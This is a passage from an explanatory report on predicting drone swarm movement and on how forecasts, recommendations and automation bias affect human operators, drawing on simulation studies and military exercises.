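Here $x_i$ is the position of member $i$, $\dot x_i$ is its velocity and $N$ is the number of members. The unknown function $\phi$ is positive at distances where members attract each other and negative where they repel. Lu and colleagues build $\phi$ from short pieces, such as straight lines, without assuming a formula for it in advance. They choose the pieces that make the calculated velocities match the observed ones as closely as possible. They then test the fitted rule by running it from new starting positions and beyond the end of the observed period.

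In one test, seven simulated particles repelled each other at close range and attracted each other further away. The fitted rule had an error of about 7 per cent and also accurately predicted the movement of 28 particles. But the method needed many separate runs, and defenders may see a particular swarm attack only once. Halving the error would take about seven times as many runs. A single run did not seem to be enough, however long it lasted, because the particles soon settled and their tracks then contained little new information.

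A numerical example shows why several rules can fit the same short track. A drone is flying 20 degrees off its flock's heading and turning back, and radar measures its heading to within about 3 degrees. The table shows how far off the drone would still be if it closed a tenth or a fifth of the difference every second.

| Time | Closes a tenth per second | Closes a fifth per second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
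| 1 second | 18.0° | 16.0° | 2.0° |
| 5 seconds | 11.8° | 6.6° | 5.3° |
| 20 seconds | 2.4° | 0.2° | 2.2° |

After one second, the difference between the two rules is smaller than the measurement error. It is clearest after about five seconds, then shrinks as the drone rejoins the flock. If a flock is already flying in formation, an observer can't learn anything about its alignment weight, because any weight would keep it on course, and so would preset routes.

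Lu and colleagues also found larger errors at distances that swarm members rarely keep from each other. If defenders have only seen the drones 50 metres apart, they have no data on how the drones will behave when they move closer together to squeeze through a gap between two hills.

Tracking mistakes can even make drones seem to follow a rule that they don't. If two drones cross paths at different heights and the radar mixes up their tracks, it will record each one turning sharply away from the other. A rule fitted to those tracks will include a strong repulsion between the drones that doesn't exist.

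### Choosing from a list of tactics

Working out which of a few known tactics a swarm is using is easier than reconstructing its rules from scratch. In *Swarm Characteristics Classification Using Neural Networks*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2024) mostly simulated ten attackers flying at ten unarmed defenders. The attackers either communicated to share out the targets or went for the nearest target without coordinating. They aimed either at a target's current position or at the point where they could intercept it. These two choices produce four tactics, so a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time.

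The networks identified the tactic correctly in 97 per cent of cases after 20 time steps, roughly a third of the time the attackers took to arrive. With 50 per cent noise in the measurements, accuracy fell to 80 per cent. The method also worked well for swarms of up to 100 attackers.

These results come from very favourable conditions. All the attackers used the same tactic throughout, and the network received every attacker's complete track, with none mixed up. Peltier and colleagues found no suitable public data from real swarms. They looked at records of a competition between American military academies, but these covered only about ten engagements and included vehicle failures and communication problems. Even in the simulation, the tactics became harder to tell apart as the attack went on. Once the attackers had destroyed some of the defenders, those that communicated had to double up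 on the remaining targets, so they looked more and more like those that did not.

Defenders can identify a swarm's tactics more accurately by making the attackers react. In *Swarm Characteristic Classification using Robust Neural Networks with Optimized Controllable Inputs*, Peltier, Kaminer and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify the attackers' tactic, using five patterns of defender movement. It was more than 90 per cent accurate with every pattern except flying straight at the attackers, which gave them little reason to manoeuvre. Another network, trained with between 1 and 15 defenders, was 75 to 94 per cent accurate with only two to five. The researchers then calculated defender paths to draw out the most revealing responses. In one simulated engagement, these paths brought the network's average confidence in the correct tactic close to 100 per cent.

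Knowing the tactic lets defenders choose the right simulation, but they still have to run it to find out where the swarm will go. The networks also divide 100 per cent probability among the four tactics they were trained to recognise, so they would mislabel a swarm using a fifth. If a tenth of attacks used tactics outside the list, 97 per cent accuracy on the rest would mean about 87 per cent overall.

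Other software tries to infer the drones' purpose. *DroneShield-AI* (2026) sorts drones' behaviour into six classes of intent and uses a graph network to analyse how swarm members relate to each other. It calls the swarm analysis workable for five or more drones, which would exclude the three-drone missions typical of Swarmer's users. It also claims that earlier swarm research with graph networks covered only cooperative control, not hostile swarms.

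### Feints and disguises

An opponent who knows that defenders are trying to predict a swarm's path can mislead them with a feint, which may delay the attack very little. Suppose a swarm starts 5 kilometres from a depot, but its real target is a bridge 1 kilometre to one side of the depot. Flying directly to the bridge at 20 metres per second would take 255 seconds. If the swarm instead flew towards the depot for 4 kilometres and then turned, the journey would take only 16 seconds longer, and the bridge's defenders would have 71 seconds' warning after the turn. Until then, any method that extrapolated the swarm's path or learned from its first 4 kilometres would have predicted that it was heading for the depot.

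Drones can change route without the change being planned in advance. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi describes Russian drones that exchange information over a mesh network and change their routes during an attack. Tollast, writing for RUSI, considers it technically easy to give even a salvo controlled by one operator some automatic response to threats. If so, a forecast could be accurate only until the defenders open fire, which is when they most need it.

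Defenders can also predict a formation's path correctly without knowing which of its members are dangerous. London Loves Business' *Ukraine unveils drone swarm tactics as Russia’s air defences come under strain* (2026) describes Ukrainian attacks that combine decoys with armed drones to exhaust Russian air defences.

Defenders can also mislead an attacking drone's software. Russian forces have painted vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse the computer vision of Ukrainian drones. In UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), the engineer Todd Humphreys explains that the painted vehicles no longer look like the images in the software's training data. He expects any one pattern to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the software on pictures of striped vehicles. Deceptive swarm movement might work for longer, because defenders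 may need tracks from many attacks to learn a new rule, while attackers can change a weight in their program before the next attack.

Some disguises waste drones, though. If attackers that can communicate want to look as if they can't, several of them have to chase the same target. Feints also can't make a drone exceed its top speed, so a circle based on that speed remains valid if the defenders have estimated the speed correctly.

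### Programs without a short list of rules

A friendly swarm can also be hard to explain if its engineers never wrote movement rules for it. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, drones try out actions in a simulator, and training adjusts their neural networks to favour the actions that earn more reward. *On Learning-Based Traffic Monitoring With a Swarm of Drones* (2025) describes drones that monitor traffic on a map divided into cells. Each drone's network receives the drone's position, the average position of the other drones, and a measure of how neglected the cells are in each of four directions. The designers chose these inputs and the reward, but training produced the rule that turns the inputs into movement. That rule is a large set of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

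The owner can still forecast such a swarm by running a copy of the network in a forward simulation. But an engineer can't tell from the network's weights what will happen when something goes wrong. Suppose four of a drone's five companions are close together and the fifth is a kilometre away, so that the average position of the five is 200 metres from the group of four. If jamming silences the distant drone and the software leaves it out, the average jumps by 200 metres. An engineer could calculate the drone's response directly from Reynolds's cohesion rule, but would have to run a learned network to find out how it responds, and the response may be strange if such jumps never occurred in training.

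In the earlier tests of a learned controller, simulated robots became less aligned as the swarm grew beyond its training size. Peltier and colleagues found that networks trained on one pattern of defender movement did well on similar patterns but struggled with different ones. Those networks classify swarms rather than steer them, and neither result comes from drones in combat. Still, both are reasons to doubt that a swarm with a learned controller will behave the same way under jamming or after heavy losses as it did in training.

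Learned image recognition adds another unknown. According to CSIS, the seven V2Us in the May 2025 incident left their planned mission after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians. To predict this, even the drones' owner would have needed to know what was on the ground and how the recognition software would classify it.

A language model could also control a swarm by turning an operator's written order into settings such as the alignment weight. If it chose the settings before take-off, the operator could read them and simulate the swarm as usual. If it revised them during the flight, a forecast would also have to simulate its future answers. A forecast with 100 simulated runs of 30 seconds each, and a new answer every 5 seconds, would need 600 answers. At one second per answer, producing them one after another would take ten minutes, or two hours if each of twelve drones had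 its own model. Designers could split the work among more computers. They could also restrict the model to a short list of tested settings and require it to announce each change before the drones act on it, so that software could simulate every option in advance.

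## Do forecasts make human operators decide better?

Even if software could simulate every option, the operator would still have to choose one. An accurate forecast doesn't help if the operator ignores it or sees it too late, and a wrong one does harm if the operator follows it. Abioye and colleagues, a team led from the University of Southampton, tested how their Markov-chain forecast of parcel deliveries affects people's choices. They also tested a fake forecast, and the results from that test make the real one look much less impressive.

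### Forty parcels in six minutes

Each participant had six minutes and £2,000 to deliver the 40 parcels, and could only add or remove drones. In missions with a forecast, the screen showed an estimated completion time in green, yellow or red, depending on whether it fell before, near or after the deadline.

Three experiments each had 60 participants. Each person flew the mission twice, once under each of two conditions, and half flew them in the opposite order so that practice would not favour either condition.

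The first experiment compared the model's forecast with no forecast. Of the 60 participants, 46 finished in time with the forecast and 29 without it. With the forecast, they took 314 seconds on average instead of 329, and the cost per parcel was practically the same. People without a forecast tended to use fewer drones for most of the mission and then add several near the end, perhaps because they realised late that they would miss the deadline.

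The forecast didn't seem to make the work harder. Participants rated their workload at 4.77 with it and 4.74 without it, and Abioye and colleagues conclude that the two were equivalent, meaning that any difference was smaller than half a point. However, the intervals they print for this test don't contain the differences they measured, so there must be an error. A rough recalculation from their averages and standard deviations, which ignores that the same people gave both ratings, puts the difference between −0.43 and 0.49 with 90 per cent confidence, just inside the half-point margin. The same method can't rule out a difference of more than half a point in the other two experiments.

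The team first published this experiment in 2024 as a separate paper, *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*. They acknowledged that they had not yet examined how the forecast's accuracy affected performance, so a reader could easily have concluded that people did better because the forecast was accurate.

### The random forecast

In the second experiment, Abioye and colleagues replaced the model's forecast with a random one. The display added between 200 and 400 seconds to the current time and showed the result as the estimated completion time. Again, 46 of 60 people finished in time, compared with 25 without a forecast. The third experiment compared the random forecast with the accurate one.

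| Experiment | Forecast | Finished in time (of 60) | Also within 10% of budget | Average number of drones | Cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29 | 19 | 5.79 | £52.85 |
| 1 | Accurate | 46 | 35 | 6.10 | £52.83 |
| 2A | None | 25 | 19 | 5.57 | £51.46 |
| 2A | Random | 46 | 25 | 6.45 | £54.40 |
| 2B | Random | 49 | 26 | 6.68 | £55.47 |
| 2B | Accurate | 46 | 30 | 6.29 | £53.51 |

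The forecast's accuracy made no visible difference to whether people met the deadline, but it may have helped them spend less. In the first two experiments, 35 people with the accurate forecast finished within 10 per cent of the budget, compared with 25 with the random one. In the direct comparison, the figures were 30 and 26, and a difference of four people in 60 could easily be chance. The average cost is slightly better evidence. With the accurate forecast, participants spent £1.96 less per parcel, or about 3.5 per cent, and used fewer drones. Both differences are statistically significant, though the difference in drones is barely so (p = 0.049).

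Abioye and colleagues adopted the 10 per cent range because only 24 of the 360 missions met both the deadline and the original £2,000 budget. Since they chose the range after seeing the results, findings that rely on it are weaker evidence than if they had fixed it in advance.

### Why a random number helped

The random forecast was biased towards alarm. At the start of the mission, it had a 20 per cent chance of showing a completion time after the six-minute deadline. After $t$ seconds, the chance was

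$$P=\frac{t+40}{200}\qquad (t\le 160)$$

so it reached 50 per cent after one minute and 100 per cent after two minutes and 40 seconds. From then on, the display always predicted failure, even if only one parcel was left. People who believed it had a good reason to add drones, and the extra drones did speed up the deliveries. The average number of drones rose sharply at around 300 seconds and then fell, perhaps because participants noticed that the forecast couldn't be right.

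This alarm helped because people without a forecast tended to use too few drones. If they had usually used too many, the alarm would have made their decisions worse. A fixed message such as "consider adding a drone" might have worked just as well, but the study did not test this. The accurate forecast may have helped partly for the same reason, since its 0.99 rule is deliberately set to show a late finishing time.

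The same thing could happen with the swarm near the village. If a display always warned that a drone was about to cross the boundary, the operator would keep turning the swarm back and no drone would reach the village. Researchers who counted only the crossings would rate this display as highly as an accurate one. To tell the two displays apart, they would also have to measure how much of the wood the drones searched.

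It is unclear how much people trusted the random forecast, because Abioye and colleagues discarded their trust questionnaire after the answers failed a reliability check. Everyone had practised with the accurate forecast, which may have made them trust the random one more. Of the 20 people who left comments after the second experiment, five complained that the estimates were inaccurate, compared with one of 20 after the first.

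Only the forecast displays showed the price of adding or removing a drone, so some of the benefit over having no forecast could have come from seeing the price. The participants were also novices recruited through Prolific, an online platform, and only 3 per cent had first-hand experience of drones or swarm robots. An experienced operator might have needed no prompting to add drones, or spotted the random forecast sooner.

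The experiments don't show that forecasts help people predict a swarm's emergent movement. The drones were under central allocation, and the forecast covered only completion time. Participants were not asked where the drones would go and didn't need to know.

### Seeing past a ten-second delay

An earlier experiment used robots that did coordinate locally. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people guided 40 simulated robots around a square 100 metres wide to find 40 targets. The operator broadcast a heading, which each robot received with a random error. The robots then repeatedly averaged their headings with their neighbours' until the headings matched. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a swarm that had broken up would miss many of them.

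Participants did this with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a predictive display. The robots moved at 0.5 metres per second, so with the delay each one was 5 metres ahead of its marker on the screen and would travel another 5 metres before a new order reached it. An operator who waited for the markers to reach the right place before ordering a turn would turn the swarm 10 metres too late, and the robots' sensors had a range of only 4 metres.

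The predictive display drew a lighter shadow ahead of each marker to show where the robot would be in 20 seconds if it kept its present speed and heading. Three seconds after the operator sent an order, the shadow covered only the next 17 seconds, ending where the order would take effect.

| Condition | Targets found | Coverage of the richest areas (m² per second) | Heading orders |
|---|---|---|---|
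| No delay | 19.86 | 1.47 | 27.81 |
| Delay | 16.71 | 0.98 | 17.76 |
| Delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 1.24 | 18.86 |

The display recovered about two thirds of the targets lost to the delay and about half of the lost coverage. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the harm caused by the delay, because results with it did not differ significantly from results without a delay. But with 21 people, a real difference of one target could easily go undetected. They also don't report a direct test of the display against the delay alone. Judging by their published p-values, a difference between two conditions had a typical error of about 1.3 targets, so the display's gain of 2.15 targets could plausibly be due to chance.

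Each shadow was a forecast for a single robot that assumed constant velocity, so the gain, if real, didn't require a model of the swarm. The shadows corrected for old positions but ignored the averaging between neighbours, so they would have been least accurate just after an order, while the robots were still settling on a heading. They also stopped where a new order took effect, so the operator never saw a forecast of how the swarm would respond.

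One benefit of the delay was that operators gave fewer orders and their swarms stayed better connected, as neglect benevolence would suggest. The display didn't lead them to give frequent orders again.

### Proposing a plan for approval

In both experiments, a machine made the forecast and a person decided how to respond. Software could instead propose an action for the person to approve. Near the village, the display might show "Turn the swarm north now?" with yes and no buttons. The operator would then only have to judge whether the suggestion is sensible, instead of working out which order prevents the crossing.

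The US Air Force tested this arrangement in an exercise called DASH 3, in which American, British and Canadian operators used planning software from seven teams. The plans covered tasks such as choosing a bomber's route and the refuelling and air defence suppression it would need. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the Air Force's own initial results: the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 per cent of them were viable; people took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable.

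The difference is large, but it compares the best software with typical human performance. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. The time saved depends on how long a person needs to review a plan, and Henley doesn't report that or how often operators approved a bad one. One participant described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. The U.S. Department of War says researchers collected data on performance and workload in the previous exercise, DASH 2, and found that AI can speed up decisions while keeping people at the centre of the process.

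Reviewing plans is harder than it sounds when nearly all of them are good. If 97 per cent of plans are viable and failures are independent, a set of ten plans has a 26 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. The operator contributes mainly by finding the bad plans, so an operator who approves everything adds nothing to the decision, even if the rules require human judgement.

War on the Rocks (2026) warns that software that filters an operator's options may remove some before anyone sees them. By contrast, an operator who gives too much weight to a recommendation can still see the alternatives. If the display near the village offered only "turn north" and "turn back", the operator might never consider splitting the swarm. The commentary attributes the problem more to institutions than to software, because commanders who reward speed encourage operators to consider fewer options.

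### Limiting the damage from a wrong order

Researchers can also design the swarm so that it doesn't depend entirely on the operator's judgement. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, warn that giving one person full control creates a single point of failure, which swarms are valued for avoiding. They simulated 100 robots choosing a new base the way honeybees choose a nest site. Without human help, most of the robots that survived chose the best site in eight of ten environments. In the other two, about 70 per cent of the swarm settled on a worse site closer to home, and less than 10 per cent reached the best one.

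An operator who knew about the better site could have helped in those two environments, but one with wrong information could have made the results worse in the other eight. Crandall and colleagues therefore limited the operator's influence. The operator can place a virtual bait that attracts robots or a repellent that drives them away, but each robot has some chance of ignoring it. Either marker expires after a while, and the operator has to wait before placing another.

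This would also limit the damage from a wrong forecast, because an order based on it would affect only some robots for a limited time. But it would weaken correct orders too. A repellent that some robots ignore would not reliably protect a village, so the operator would still need a fence or a stop command that every drone obeys. Crandall and colleagues presented a preliminary design and had not yet tested it with users.

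### Steering through a robot sheepdog

In a third arrangement, the person sets the aim and a machine does the steering. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026) tested this with a swarm that nobody could command directly, so people worked through a robot helper, as a shepherd works through a dog. Twenty-four people in virtual reality headsets had 90 seconds to drive 25 simulated flock members into a pen. The flock members followed Reynolds's three rules and also moved away from the helper.

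Participants used two methods of control. In one, they drove the helper with a joystick. In the other, they pressed buttons to make it circle left or right around the flock, drive the flock towards the pen, or stop. For the drive command, the software continually calculated a target position for the helper:

$$P=C-(R+d)\,\hat u$$

Here $C$ is the centre of the flock's outline, $R$ is the distance from $C$ to the outline's furthest corner, $d$ is a safety margin, and $\hat u$ is the direction from the flock to the pen. If $R$ is 15 metres and $d$ is 5, the helper heads for a point 20 metres from the flock's centre, on the side away from the pen. When the flock drifts or changes shape, the point moves with it.

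On average, participants penned about 20 flock members with the buttons and 10 with the joystick. Their workload was also lower with the buttons, at 9.66 compared with 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Both methods worked better with a tightly knit flock than with a loose one. Yadav and colleagues had expected the buttons to help most with the loose flock but did not find this.

The software's advantage was that it could correct the helper's position many times a second, so nobody had to predict the flock's movement far in advance. It didn't show participants a forecast, and they still had to judge when to stop circling and start driving. This approach works well when corrections take effect quickly, and the simulation had no communication delay. Near the village, where a correction takes 12 seconds to reach the swarm and turn it, the software would need its own forecast.

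The helper also had perfect information about every flock member's position, and there were no obstacles. Even so, a single straggler could pull the calculated centre away from the rest of the flock, so the researchers made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. That is a sensible way to herd most of a flock, but it would be dangerous if one of the stragglers were an armed drone.

Although the buttons doubled the average score, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick. One said they liked to have control at all times. When asked for their ideal method, 14 participants suggested combining the two, and Yadav and colleagues recommend letting people override the helper when the flock splits. But people who prefer the less effective method may also override the helper when it is doing well.

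### Too much trust and too little

An operator can rely on a forecast too much or too little. Over-reliance is called automation bias, and it takes two forms. An operator makes an error of omission by failing to notice four drones drifting towards the village because the software gave no warning. Turning the swarm back because of a false warning, although the map clearly shows it flying away, is an error of commission. Rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine is called algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this.

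More accurate forecasts can reduce operators' mistrust, but they can also increase over-reliance, because an operator who has seen a hundred correct forecasts has little reason to check the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

False alarms could have the opposite effect. Suppose a swarm is on course to cross the village boundary in 1 of every 100 half-minute periods. The software warns of 95 per cent of these crossings, but also gives a warning in 5 per cent of the safe periods. It will then give about five false alarms for every correct warning. An operator who starts ignoring the warnings will usually be right to do so, but will also ignore the warnings of real crossings.

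Recent military experiments have found both kinds of error, though none of them involved a swarm. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target to identify, showed them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets' trust was better calibrated, and they were less than half as likely to follow mistaken advice from the machine, according to Defense One (2026). Their training may explain this, but the experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of how the academy selects students. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed the survey.

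*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found that Israeli military personnel tended to mistrust advice from a machine. Its two experiments had 2,015 participants, who used a replica of a real targeting aid. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) notes in *AI for Military Support* that the mistrust was especially strong when a strike threatened heavy collateral damage, and that explaining the machine's advice reduced the mistrust. One of the researchers, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), says that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the machine.

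But a lower approval rate may reflect good judgment, such as when an officer hesitates over a machine's recommendation for a strike that would kill many civilians. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, so researchers can measure it only if they know the right answer, which is much easier with a simulated swarm than with a targeting decision.

### Measuring whether people rely on a forecast wisely

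Researchers can measure how much operators rely on advice by asking for a decision before and after they see it, as *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does with drone operators. Suppose an operator says whether the swarm will cross the boundary, sees the forecast and then answers again. The forecast contradicts the first answer in 100 cases and is right in 70 of them. The operator switches to the forecast in 63 of those 70 cases, but also in 21 of the 30 cases in which the first answer was right. The final answer is therefore right in 72 cases. That is far more than the 30 in which the first answer was right, but only two more than the operator would get by always following the forecast.

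Abioye and colleagues didn't record decisions this way, so their results can't show how often the random forecast led someone to abandon a good decision.

Simpler tests of over-reliance can mislead. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several, including one by which reliance is excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the suggestions are correct. By this test, nobody should accept more than 90 per cent of forecasts that are right 90 per cent of the time. But if an operator can't tell which forecasts are wrong, accepting them all gives 90 per cent correct answers to a yes-or-no question, while rejecting a random tenth gives only 82 per cent. Another test in the list, whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, avoids this problem.

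### The time it takes to check

An operator needs time to check forecasts in order to reject only the wrong ones. If the software predicts a crossing near the village 40 seconds ahead and an order needs 12 seconds to take effect, the operator has 28 seconds to check the warning and respond. A 20-second warning leaves only 8 seconds.

Several warnings at once can use up the time an operator has to respond. If three parts of the swarm trigger 40-second warnings simultaneously and each check takes 12 seconds, the operator finishes the third check after 36 seconds, 8 seconds too late to act on that warning. Faster forecasting software wouldn't help unless it gave earlier warnings or made them easier to check.

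An operator has to judge a forecast while there is still time to act on it. They can check its inputs, such as the age of the position reports and the strength of the wind, or how accurate the last few forecasts were. The random parcel forecast was fairly easy to catch this way because its predicted time remaining jumped by an average of 67 seconds between consecutive estimates. A simulation with the wrong alignment weight would be much harder to catch because its forecasts would change smoothly and look plausible.

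Designers therefore have to decide what the swarm does if the operator hasn't finished checking in time. If it turns back by default, the village is safer, but every false alarm that the operator fails to cancel interrupts the search. Carrying on by default avoids these interruptions, but drones may cross the boundary before a busy operator has decided whether to allow it.
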